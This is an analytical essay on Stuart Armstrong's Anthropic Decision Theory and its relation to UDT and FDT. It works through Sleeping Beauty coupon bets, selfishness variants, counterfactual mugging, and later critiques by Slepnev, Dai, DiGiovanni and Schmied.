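Each woman has her own utility function, and a copy doesn't know which is hers because she doesn't know her own name. With a fair incubator this makes no difference, since both functions give the same price. But suppose that heads produces Sleeping Beauty nine times in ten. If both women are physically selfish, Sleeping Beauty's best price for the tails coupon is about 53p and Snow White's is about 91p. Adding the two functions gives 67p, but that means choosing to count the two women equally. Under Dai's formula, whoever writes the utility function must make that choice, and Armstrong's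 principles don't settle it either.

Learning her name can also cause trouble where learning her room did not. A commenter on Beluga's post noticed that someone who averages over the people she might be pays 50 cents for the tails ticket, but 67 once she hears which of two equally likely cells she is in. That seems odd, because the cell has nothing to do with the payoff. In that example heads could fill either cell, so the cells work like Armstrong's names. A psychologically selfish Beauty has a version of the same problem. Suppose that the copies learn their names and the coupon costs 60p. By Sleeping Beauty's own lights, buying is worth

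¼(−0.60) + ½(0.40) = 0.05,

so she gains 5p. But if Snow White buys too, that costs Sleeping Beauty 15p, because she cares about Snow White in the heads world where only Snow White exists. Snow White's position is the same. If each does what is best for herself, they both buy, and each expects to be 10p worse off than if neither had. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

In ADT they can escape it by treating their decisions as linked. If both believe they will choose alike, both refuse at 60p, and the belief comes true. Armstrong admits that a causal decision theorist, who counts only what her own choice causes, could object to building linked decisions into a principle. He suggests treating the principle as a deal that selfish agents would want everybody to keep. UDT1.1 can reach the same price if the copies choose a policy before they hear their names, but again only if someone has first given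 the two women equal weight in one utility function.

The two kinds of selfishness also cause a problem within the 2017 paper. Armstrong says there that a selfish presumptuous philosopher bets at even odds, because he doesn't care what the other philosophers win. That is true of a psychologically selfish philosopher. Now suppose that he is physically selfish, and that the one philosopher in the smaller universe is equally likely to be any of the *N* in the larger one. He exists in the smaller universe with probability only 1/*N*, so buying the larger-universe coupon is worth

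½ × (1/*N*)(−*x*) + ½(1 − *x*),

which is positive up to *N*/(*N* + 1). Those are the same extreme odds that a total utilitarian accepts. The claim about even odds fits the 2011 paper, which had only one kind of selfishness, and it looks like something that the revision missed. It also weakens Armstrong's explanation of why the philosopher seems absurd. People would have to picture him as selfish in the psychological sense in particular.

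Armstrong doubts that selfishness is a stable idea, and says in a footnote that agents who can change their definition of selfishness will have reason to do so. Dai didn't have a settled view either. In 2011 he suggested looking at UDASSA, his older proposal for weighting observers by how simply they can be specified. Yet in *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"* he says he had moved away from it before he came up with UDT.

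### Agents with different tastes

Armstrong's three principles apply to identical copies. For agents who differ, he claims only that following ADT secures certain gains, and he says explicitly that he isn't presenting ADT as the ideal decision theory. He imagines a magical brand that forces its bearers to cooperate with one another. A causal decision theorist would refuse the brand, but a common ancestor of the agents would want them all to take it. Self-confirming linkings are supposed to produce the same cooperation without magic, provided that people can commit in advance.

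Armstrong's example has two Beauties who support the same cause. Each has an independent 50% chance of liking something about the coupon, such as its colour, enough to value it at 5p above its face value. Neither benefits from the other's enjoyment. If the coupon costs less than £0.67, they can safely believe that they will decide alike, because an agent with that belief will buy whether or not she likes the colour. They can also believe it if the price is above about £0.72, because both will refuse.

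Between those prices, the Beauties can make their belief that they will choose alike false by acting on it. At a price *x* of 68p, the belief implies that buying the coupon is worth 1 − 3*x*/2 pounds to a Beauty who doesn't care about the colour. That is a loss of 2p, so she refuses. A keen Beauty gets an extra 5p of enjoyment from her own coupon however the coin lands, so buying is worth 1.05 − 3*x*/2 pounds to her. That is a gain of 3p, so she buys. The belief is therefore false whenever their tastes differ in this way.

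Without the link, a keen Beauty counts only her own purchase, which is worth

½(0.05 − *x*) + ½(1.05 − *x*) = 0.55 − *x*.

She refuses at 68p, and so does a Beauty with no feelings about the colour. They end up making the same decision after all, but only because neither of them relied on it. (By these sums the range should really end at 70p. Above that, a keen Beauty refuses even if she assumes that the other will do as she does.)

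Nobody buys at 68p, which seems a pity, and Armstrong says that one would like to extend the result to such prices. In a footnote he asks whether the agents are supposed to decide before or after they find out their tastes. He doesn't answer the question or calculate what difference it makes, though the calculation is short.

Consider the rule "buy if you are keen", chosen before anyone knows her taste. On heads, the one Beauty buys half the time. On tails, the two Beauties buy one coupon between them on average. A Beauty also expects 2.5p of enjoyment of her own, if she counts whoever wakes on heads as herself. The rule is worth

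¼(−*x*) + ½(1 − *x*) + 0.025 = 0.525 − 3*x*/4,

so a keen Beauty should buy at any price up to 70p. Now suppose that she chooses only after finding out that she is keen, and knows that the other Beauty, if there is one, has a 50% chance of being keen and buying too. Her sum is

½(0.05 − *x*) + ½[(1.05 − *x*) + ½(1 − *x*)] = 0.8 − 5*x*/4,

and her top price is only 64p. Before she knew her taste, she expected twice as many purchases on tails as on heads. Now she expects only one and a half times as many, because she is sure of her own purchase in both worlds while still giving each world a probability of ½.

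UDT1.1 specifies that an agent picks her policy before she receives her input, which includes her taste. Keen Beauties buy at 68p and the others refuse. This earns an average of 1.5p per run of the experiment, while Armstrong's linking earns nothing. ADT could do as well if its agents linked their policies instead of their individual decisions. That would fit the "conditional decisions" Armstrong used for Beauty's die in 2011, but the 2017 definition doesn't require it.

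The repair works because the two Beauties run the same code and have the same chance of being keen. If someone had built one of them to like the colour and the other not to care, there would be no earlier point at which they were alike, and UDT1.1 wouldn't determine what they should do together. As *SUDT* acknowledges, the only games that anyone knew how to solve with UDT in 2014 were very symmetric ones.

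### Dividing the gains

Agents who are not identical may also agree that they should cooperate but disagree about how. Suppose that two agents who can't communicate must each pick left or right. If both pick left, the first gets £3 and the second £1. If both pick right, the first gets £1 and the second £3. If they pick differently, neither gets anything. "We both pick left" is a self-confirming linking, since each agent does best to pick left if she expects the other to. "We both pick right" is self-confirming for the same reason. ADT doesn't determine which of the two the agents should adopt, and if each adopts the one that favours her, they get nothing.

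Armstrong acknowledges that ADT is incomplete until someone adds a "fair" way of dividing gains, or at least one that the agents accept, and he assumes for the rest of the paper that there is one. His tasteful Beauties face a version of the same problem, because keen agents and the others can prefer different linkings. Identical copies don't have this problem, because neither can expect to gain at the other's expense when both follow the same strategy.

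UDT1.1 has the same gap, because Dai gave no rule for dividing gains between programs with different goals.

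## The charge that it is only UDT, and Armstrong's replies

Armstrong conceded most of the charge before anyone made it. In early 2011 he set out to find a new theory of anthropics that could handle copying, deleting and merging people. Three weeks later he wrote that he had come full circle, because UDT already had such a theory built in. In the 2017 revision of his paper, he calls ADT nothing but the anthropic version of two far more general theories, UDT and functional decision theory (FDT). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed FDT, which is closely related to UDT.

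The reader who challenged him in 2017 also objected to the name FDT. He wanted everyone to call the state of the art UDT1.1 until someone had an idea good enough to be called UDT1.2. He was probably Vladimir Slepnev, who writes on LessWrong as cousin_it. Someone arguing the same side later in the thread mentions having helped to devise formal versions of UDT, and *SUDT* credits cousin_it with models of that kind. Armstrong agreed that ADT is "nothing but a fragment of UDT applied to anthropic problems" and is of no interest as decision theory. He still presented it separately because its assumptions were more natural, its results mattered to people who study anthropics, and he had hoped it would lead those people to UDT.

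### Fewer and more natural assumptions

In *Publication of “Anthropic Decision Theory”*, his 2017 announcement of the revised paper, Armstrong wrote that his approach generally needs fewer and more natural assumptions than UDT does.

Armstrong's theory certainly needs less machinery than UDT. A reader can follow his coupon argument without Dai's world programs or mathematical intuition subroutine. A commenter on the announcement (again probably Slepnev) sorted UDT's problems by difficulty. In the easiest, we know where all the copies are, but the agent doesn't know which one it is. He put Armstrong's work in this group and said that we can solve such problems by treating them as single-player games with imperfect information. The problems are harder when the agent must first find its copies in the world, harder still when it has limited computing power, and hardest when it faces other powerful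 agents. Much of the UDT machinery that Armstrong leaves out is for these harder cases.

Whether his assumptions are also weaker is a separate question. We can test this with counterfactual mugging, where nobody is unsure who they are. Before the toss, the agent wants to be one that pays Omega on heads, because Omega rewards such agents on tails and they end up $4,950 better off on average. If it foresaw that it would refuse, it would be willing to spend up to that amount on a device that forced it to pay. Diachronic consistency is supposed to rule out this sort of conflict between what an agent wants beforehand and what it later does.

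Under the axiom's original wording, the agent could refuse to pay Omega. That wording covered only versions of an agent with the same knowledge, and by the time Omega asks for the money, the agent has learned that the coin landed heads. But Armstrong dropped it to deal with the Beauty who rolls a die at each waking. Once the axiom covers conditional decisions, "if it lands heads, pay" is one of them, and the agent has to stick to it. It would be hard to defend binding the agent only while it still thinks both results are possible. That restriction would cover the die, since Beauty can roll a six whichever way the coin landed, and it would exclude the mugging. But if Omega asked for the money by mistake in one tails case out of ten thousand, being asked would no longer prove heads, and the agent would have to pay after all.

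Now suppose Omega creates the agent after the toss, explains the arrangement, and asks for $100. This agent has no earlier self who wanted to pay. But under Armstrong's second principle, the origin of a problem makes no difference to the right decision, so the new agent should pay too. His first two principles therefore already give UDT's answer to counterfactual mugging.

In 2011, Armstrong discussed a problem by the LessWrong user Psy-Kosh. Ten people who care about the same charity sit in separate rooms. A coin toss makes one of them a "decider" on heads and nine of them deciders on tails. If the deciders all say "yea", the charity gets $100 on heads and $1,000 on tails. If they all say "nay", it gets $700 either way. Beforehand, everyone prefers "nay", because "yea" is worth only $550 on average. But someone who learns that she is a decider should think tails 90% likely, and then "yea"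 seems to be worth $910. Armstrong still chose "nay", which is also UDT's answer. When a reader pressed him about the problem, he replied that ADT with precommitments simplifies to a version of UDT in non-anthropic situations.

Armstrong's gain is therefore mostly a narrower scope. Someone who cares only about Sleeping Beauty can ignore everything else, but the principles also have consequences for other problems, some of them controversial. Even Dai has called counterfactual mugging more an interesting puzzle than a case with a definitive answer.

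In 2011 Armstrong had doubts of his own about a related case, adapted from Bostrom. Adam and Eve have a 50% chance of producing a trillion trillion descendants. Everyone is selfish. One coupon pays the couple £1 if they have no descendants, and another pays them £1 if they do. Adam and Eve value the two coupons equally. Now suppose everyone begins life as a fully rational baby who doesn't yet know who it is. If there are a trillion trillion descendants, the baby is almost certainly one of them and would get nothing from the second coupon. It therefore values the first coupon about 500 billion trillion times as highly as the second. If it can commit itself, it will still trade at that rate after learning that it is Adam.

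Armstrong then considered people who never go through this stage but act on the commitments they would have made in it. He thought this might help them agree on a fair division of goods, but he didn't find it obvious that they should do it when nobody is around to exploit their inconsistency. The first two principles don't strictly cover these people, because they are selfish and want different things. But the agent that Omega creates after the toss raises the same doubt, since it too would be keeping a commitment it never had a chance to make.

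### A paper for people who study anthropics

One reader in the 2017 thread supported Armstrong's second reason from experience. A couple of years earlier, this reader had found explanations of UDT, but they seemed too complicated to apply to anthropics. ADT was one of two sources through which the subject first made sense to the reader, who still recommended it as the best short explanation of how to reason about anthropics.

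Someone, probably Slepnev, replied that Dai's explanations had been good enough for him and others to build several formal versions of UDT. He added that a problem Gary Drescher posed in 2010 was far more advanced than anything people had discussed in connection with ADT or FDT. He granted that popular explanations of UDT might be poor, but he didn't see why that called for a different name. The reader agreed and said the comment hadn't been meant as an argument for a different name.

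Both replies seem right. A clear explanation for people who have never heard of UDT is worth writing, and Armstrong's results are relevant to problems they have. For instance, SIA breaks down when the expected number of observers is infinite, but Armstrong points out that ADT still works if utilities are bounded. He could still have written the same paper and called the theory "UDT for anthropic problems".

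Armstrong's plan to draw people to UDT depended on getting the paper published in a journal. He submitted it to *Philosophical Quarterly*, *Philosophical Review*, *Mind*, *Synthese*, *Erkenntnis*, *Journal of Philosophy* and *Harvard Review of Philosophy*. Some asked him to revise and resubmit, which he did, but all seven eventually rejected it. By his account, the reviewers either thought the paper wasn't important enough or were committed to assigning anthropic probabilities. He conceded that he might have explained it badly, though the reviewers disagreed about what was bad. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where he worked, published it as a technical report.

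His broader explanation was that few if any philosophers work on anthropic reasoning in general, but many work on anthropic probability. To them, he was answering the wrong question and calling theirs meaningless, without citing the work in probability and decision theory that might have supported him. If he was right, this weakens his second reason too, because the specialists he was writing for were the ones who didn't want the paper.

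A philosopher who did like ADT would have had trouble moving on to UDT, because there was no academic paper on it. Dai had given up on academic publishing after an internship, when a cryptography conference rejected his idea and the comments suggested that none of the reviewers had understood it. The commenter who sorted UDT's problems by difficulty thought that he should have written the paper himself, and said he was trying again. The philosopher Hilary Greaves later said in a podcast interview that nobody had written up these theories as rigorously as causal and evidential decision theory, so she was unsure whether they were real competitors.

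### Bets without beliefs

The remaining objections apply to UDT as much as to ADT. Beauty can use either theory to decide which bets to take, but not to decide what to believe about the coin. In 2011, Armstrong regarded this as a strength. He thought that if one agent endorsed SIA and another SSA, but they made all the same decisions, their beliefs were just "empty slogans".

In 2017 a reader asked whether refusing to assign these probabilities would undermine everyday reasoning. A Boltzmann brain, formed by chance out of random particles, may exist somewhere with exactly your memories. The reader wondered how you could bet on an ordinary coin if you can't say how likely you are to be that brain. Armstrong had no problem with a 50% probability that such a brain exists, but he objected to asking which of the two you are, because in his view you are both and control what both do. The Boltzmann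 brain's decisions rarely have consequences, so you can usually ignore it.

The reader then asked where the 50% comes from. Armstrong's non-anthropic probabilities are supposed to be those of an outside observer, but these depend on which universe the observer is looking at, which is one of the things you are trying to find out. Armstrong answered that SSA and SIA need the same starting probabilities, so ADT is no worse off, and that one can use whatever prior one prefers. This works as a defence against SSA and SIA, but it leaves open which prior to use, and UDT users also need to know that before they can put a number on P(*w*).

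Dai has come to doubt the approach for another reason. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he notes that UDT turns rival approaches to anthropic reasoning into different preferences, which seems to sidestep the problem. He asks whether that is right and, if so, where the preferences come from. The worry is reasonable, because someone who thinks heads has a probability of 1/3 doesn't normally take this to be a fact about what they want.

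In another LessWrong exchange, somebody suggested recovering beliefs from decisions by making the probability of being a given copy proportional to how much good an extra dollar would do that copy. But then the probability would change if the bet were in hours instead of dollars, and it's unclear what it would be for someone who is only thinking and has nothing to decide. The person who raised these difficulties had settled on using UDT for decisions and UDASSA, Dai's older theory, for where to expect to find oneself, but admitted that the two don't connect and that they were still confused about what to expect next given what one sees now.

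### Whether UDT can learn the odds

Repeating the experiment doesn't settle how to count correct guesses. A commenter who complained that UDT "mostly pushes the problem under the rug" argued that anyone who goes through many copying experiments must see some long-run frequency. Armstrong had already addressed this in 2011. If you run the incubator a million times and every copy guesses tails, about two thirds of the copies will be right. But if you take the share of correct guesses in each run and average over the runs, guessing heads does just as well.

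In *UDT can learn anthropic probabilities*, Slepnev (2018) described a game in which experience still matters. In one version, there is a 1 in 11 chance that tomorrow there will be 100 of you, and otherwise nothing happens. You choose between a dollar for each copy if the copying happens and a dollar for yourself if it doesn't. The odds in favor of copying are 10 to 1 under SIA and 1 to 10 under SSA. No memories are erased, so you can play repeatedly and remember the results.

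Slepnev gave a UDT agent a utility function that weights each copy's welfare by the average of its SSA and SIA probabilities. You might expect this agent to stay undecided between the two for ever. In fact, the copies that remember being copied in most rounds bet on being copied again, and the others bet against it. A copy that has gone through the copying once has ten times as much weight under SIA as under SSA. In its next choice, the outcome where it is copied again therefore has a share of

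10/11 × 10/11 + 1/11 × 1/11 = 101/121,

or about 83%, of the weight.

A sceptical commenter, apparently Armstrong, wavered on whether this was a deep result. He pointed out that, with the right utility function, an agent's bets can match any way of updating, including ways no Bayesian would accept. For example, an agent might value its copies' money after heads, tails, heads, but stop valuing it after one more toss, whatever the result.

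That seems to rule out "learning" in the ordinary sense. The agent began with half its concern on each way of counting, and its copies have only worked out which part of that concern their choices affect. Slepnev himself said that an agnostic couldn't tell what was being learned. He shows that an updateless agent can respond to a history of being copied, but an ADT agent with the same utility function and conditional decisions would respond the same way.

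### Updating and commitment

Anthony DiGiovanni argues in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) that we don't need to justify anthropic beliefs through bets. He defends combining SSA or SIA with evidential decision theory (EDT), which judges an action by what you would expect to happen given that you take it. An evidential Beauty counts the coupons at both tails wakings, so if she also accepts SIA, she pays up to 80 cents for a ticket and loses money.

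The standard objection uses a pair of bets that DiGiovanni takes from Briggs (2010). In round numbers:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on Sunday | +$17 | −$14 |
| Bet at each waking | −$19 | +$6, twice |
| Total | −$2 | −$2 |

Beauty takes the Sunday bet, which is worth $1.50 on average. When she wakes, she gives tails a probability of 2/3 and counts both tails bets, so she values the waking bet at ⅓ × (−19) + ⅔ × 12, or about $1.67. She takes it too, and together the bets lose her $2 whether the coin landed heads or tails. An ADT or UDT agent uses the coin's ordinary odds, values the waking bet at −$3.50, and refuses it.

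DiGiovanni replies that Beauty will commit to refusing the waking bet if she gets the chance on Sunday, when she has nothing to update on. If she can't commit, she will wake up believing that tails is likelier, and he doesn't see why she should turn down a bet that looks good to her because of one she took earlier. He compares this to the view that you should commit to paying in counterfactual mugging if you can, but shouldn't pay if you are "born into" the problem. He also finds it strange that the case against a belief should depend on what the believer values. Beauty loses nothing by the double counting if she doesn't care about her other selves, but whether she cares about them can hardly be evidence of how the coin landed.

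DiGiovanni admits that he can't refute someone who holds that decisions should be optimal according to the prior. He also notes that an updateless agent's anthropic beliefs don't affect its choices, so someone could believe SIA and still bet as Armstrong recommends. The real conflict is over Armstrong's second principle. DiGiovanni thinks Beauty and the people in the incubator have good reason to bet differently, because she can commit herself on Sunday and they can't.

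Academic philosophers have disagreed about commitment for much longer. In Edward McClennen's 1990 theory of resolute choice, an agent carries out the plan it made even if it would now prefer something else. This applies to Sleeping Beauty, who can stick to what she decided on Sunday, but not to a person the incubator has just created, who has no earlier plan. Christopher Meacham's "cohesive" decision theory, published in 2010, a year before Armstrong wrote his paper, is closer to ADT because it has agents do what they would have bound themselves to do, whether or not they ever had the chance. When commenters brought up Meacham's theory, Dai agreed that it looks equivalent to an updateless form of causal or evidential decision theory, though it doesn't treat agents as programs.

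More recently, Schmied suggested in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* that LessWrong's theorists stop telling people that it is rational to pay in cases like these. They could instead advise people to commit, as soon as possible, to doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Schmied thinks that this gives the same advice as FDT and is easier to accept, but doubts that it can permanently avoid the deeper metaphysical questions. Dai replied that he didn't want to give up the word "rational". He would rather look for an account on which people can do what is rational at all times, without having to force their future selves to be irrational.

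Schmied also mentions a division of the theories in which UDT is FDT plus a theory of anthropics. A simple version of FDT does worse than UDT when Omega replaces the coin in counterfactual mugging with something that could never have come out differently, such as a digit of pi. If that division is right, Armstrong gave FDT too much credit in 2017 when he called ADT the anthropic version of both theories, since the part he needed came from UDT.

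Schmied's commitment fits Armstrong's first principle well, but it doesn't settle the incubator case. The people in that case can't commit until they exist, and by then those who accept SIA already think tails is twice as likely as heads. They still have to choose between those odds and the coin's even odds when deciding whether to commit.
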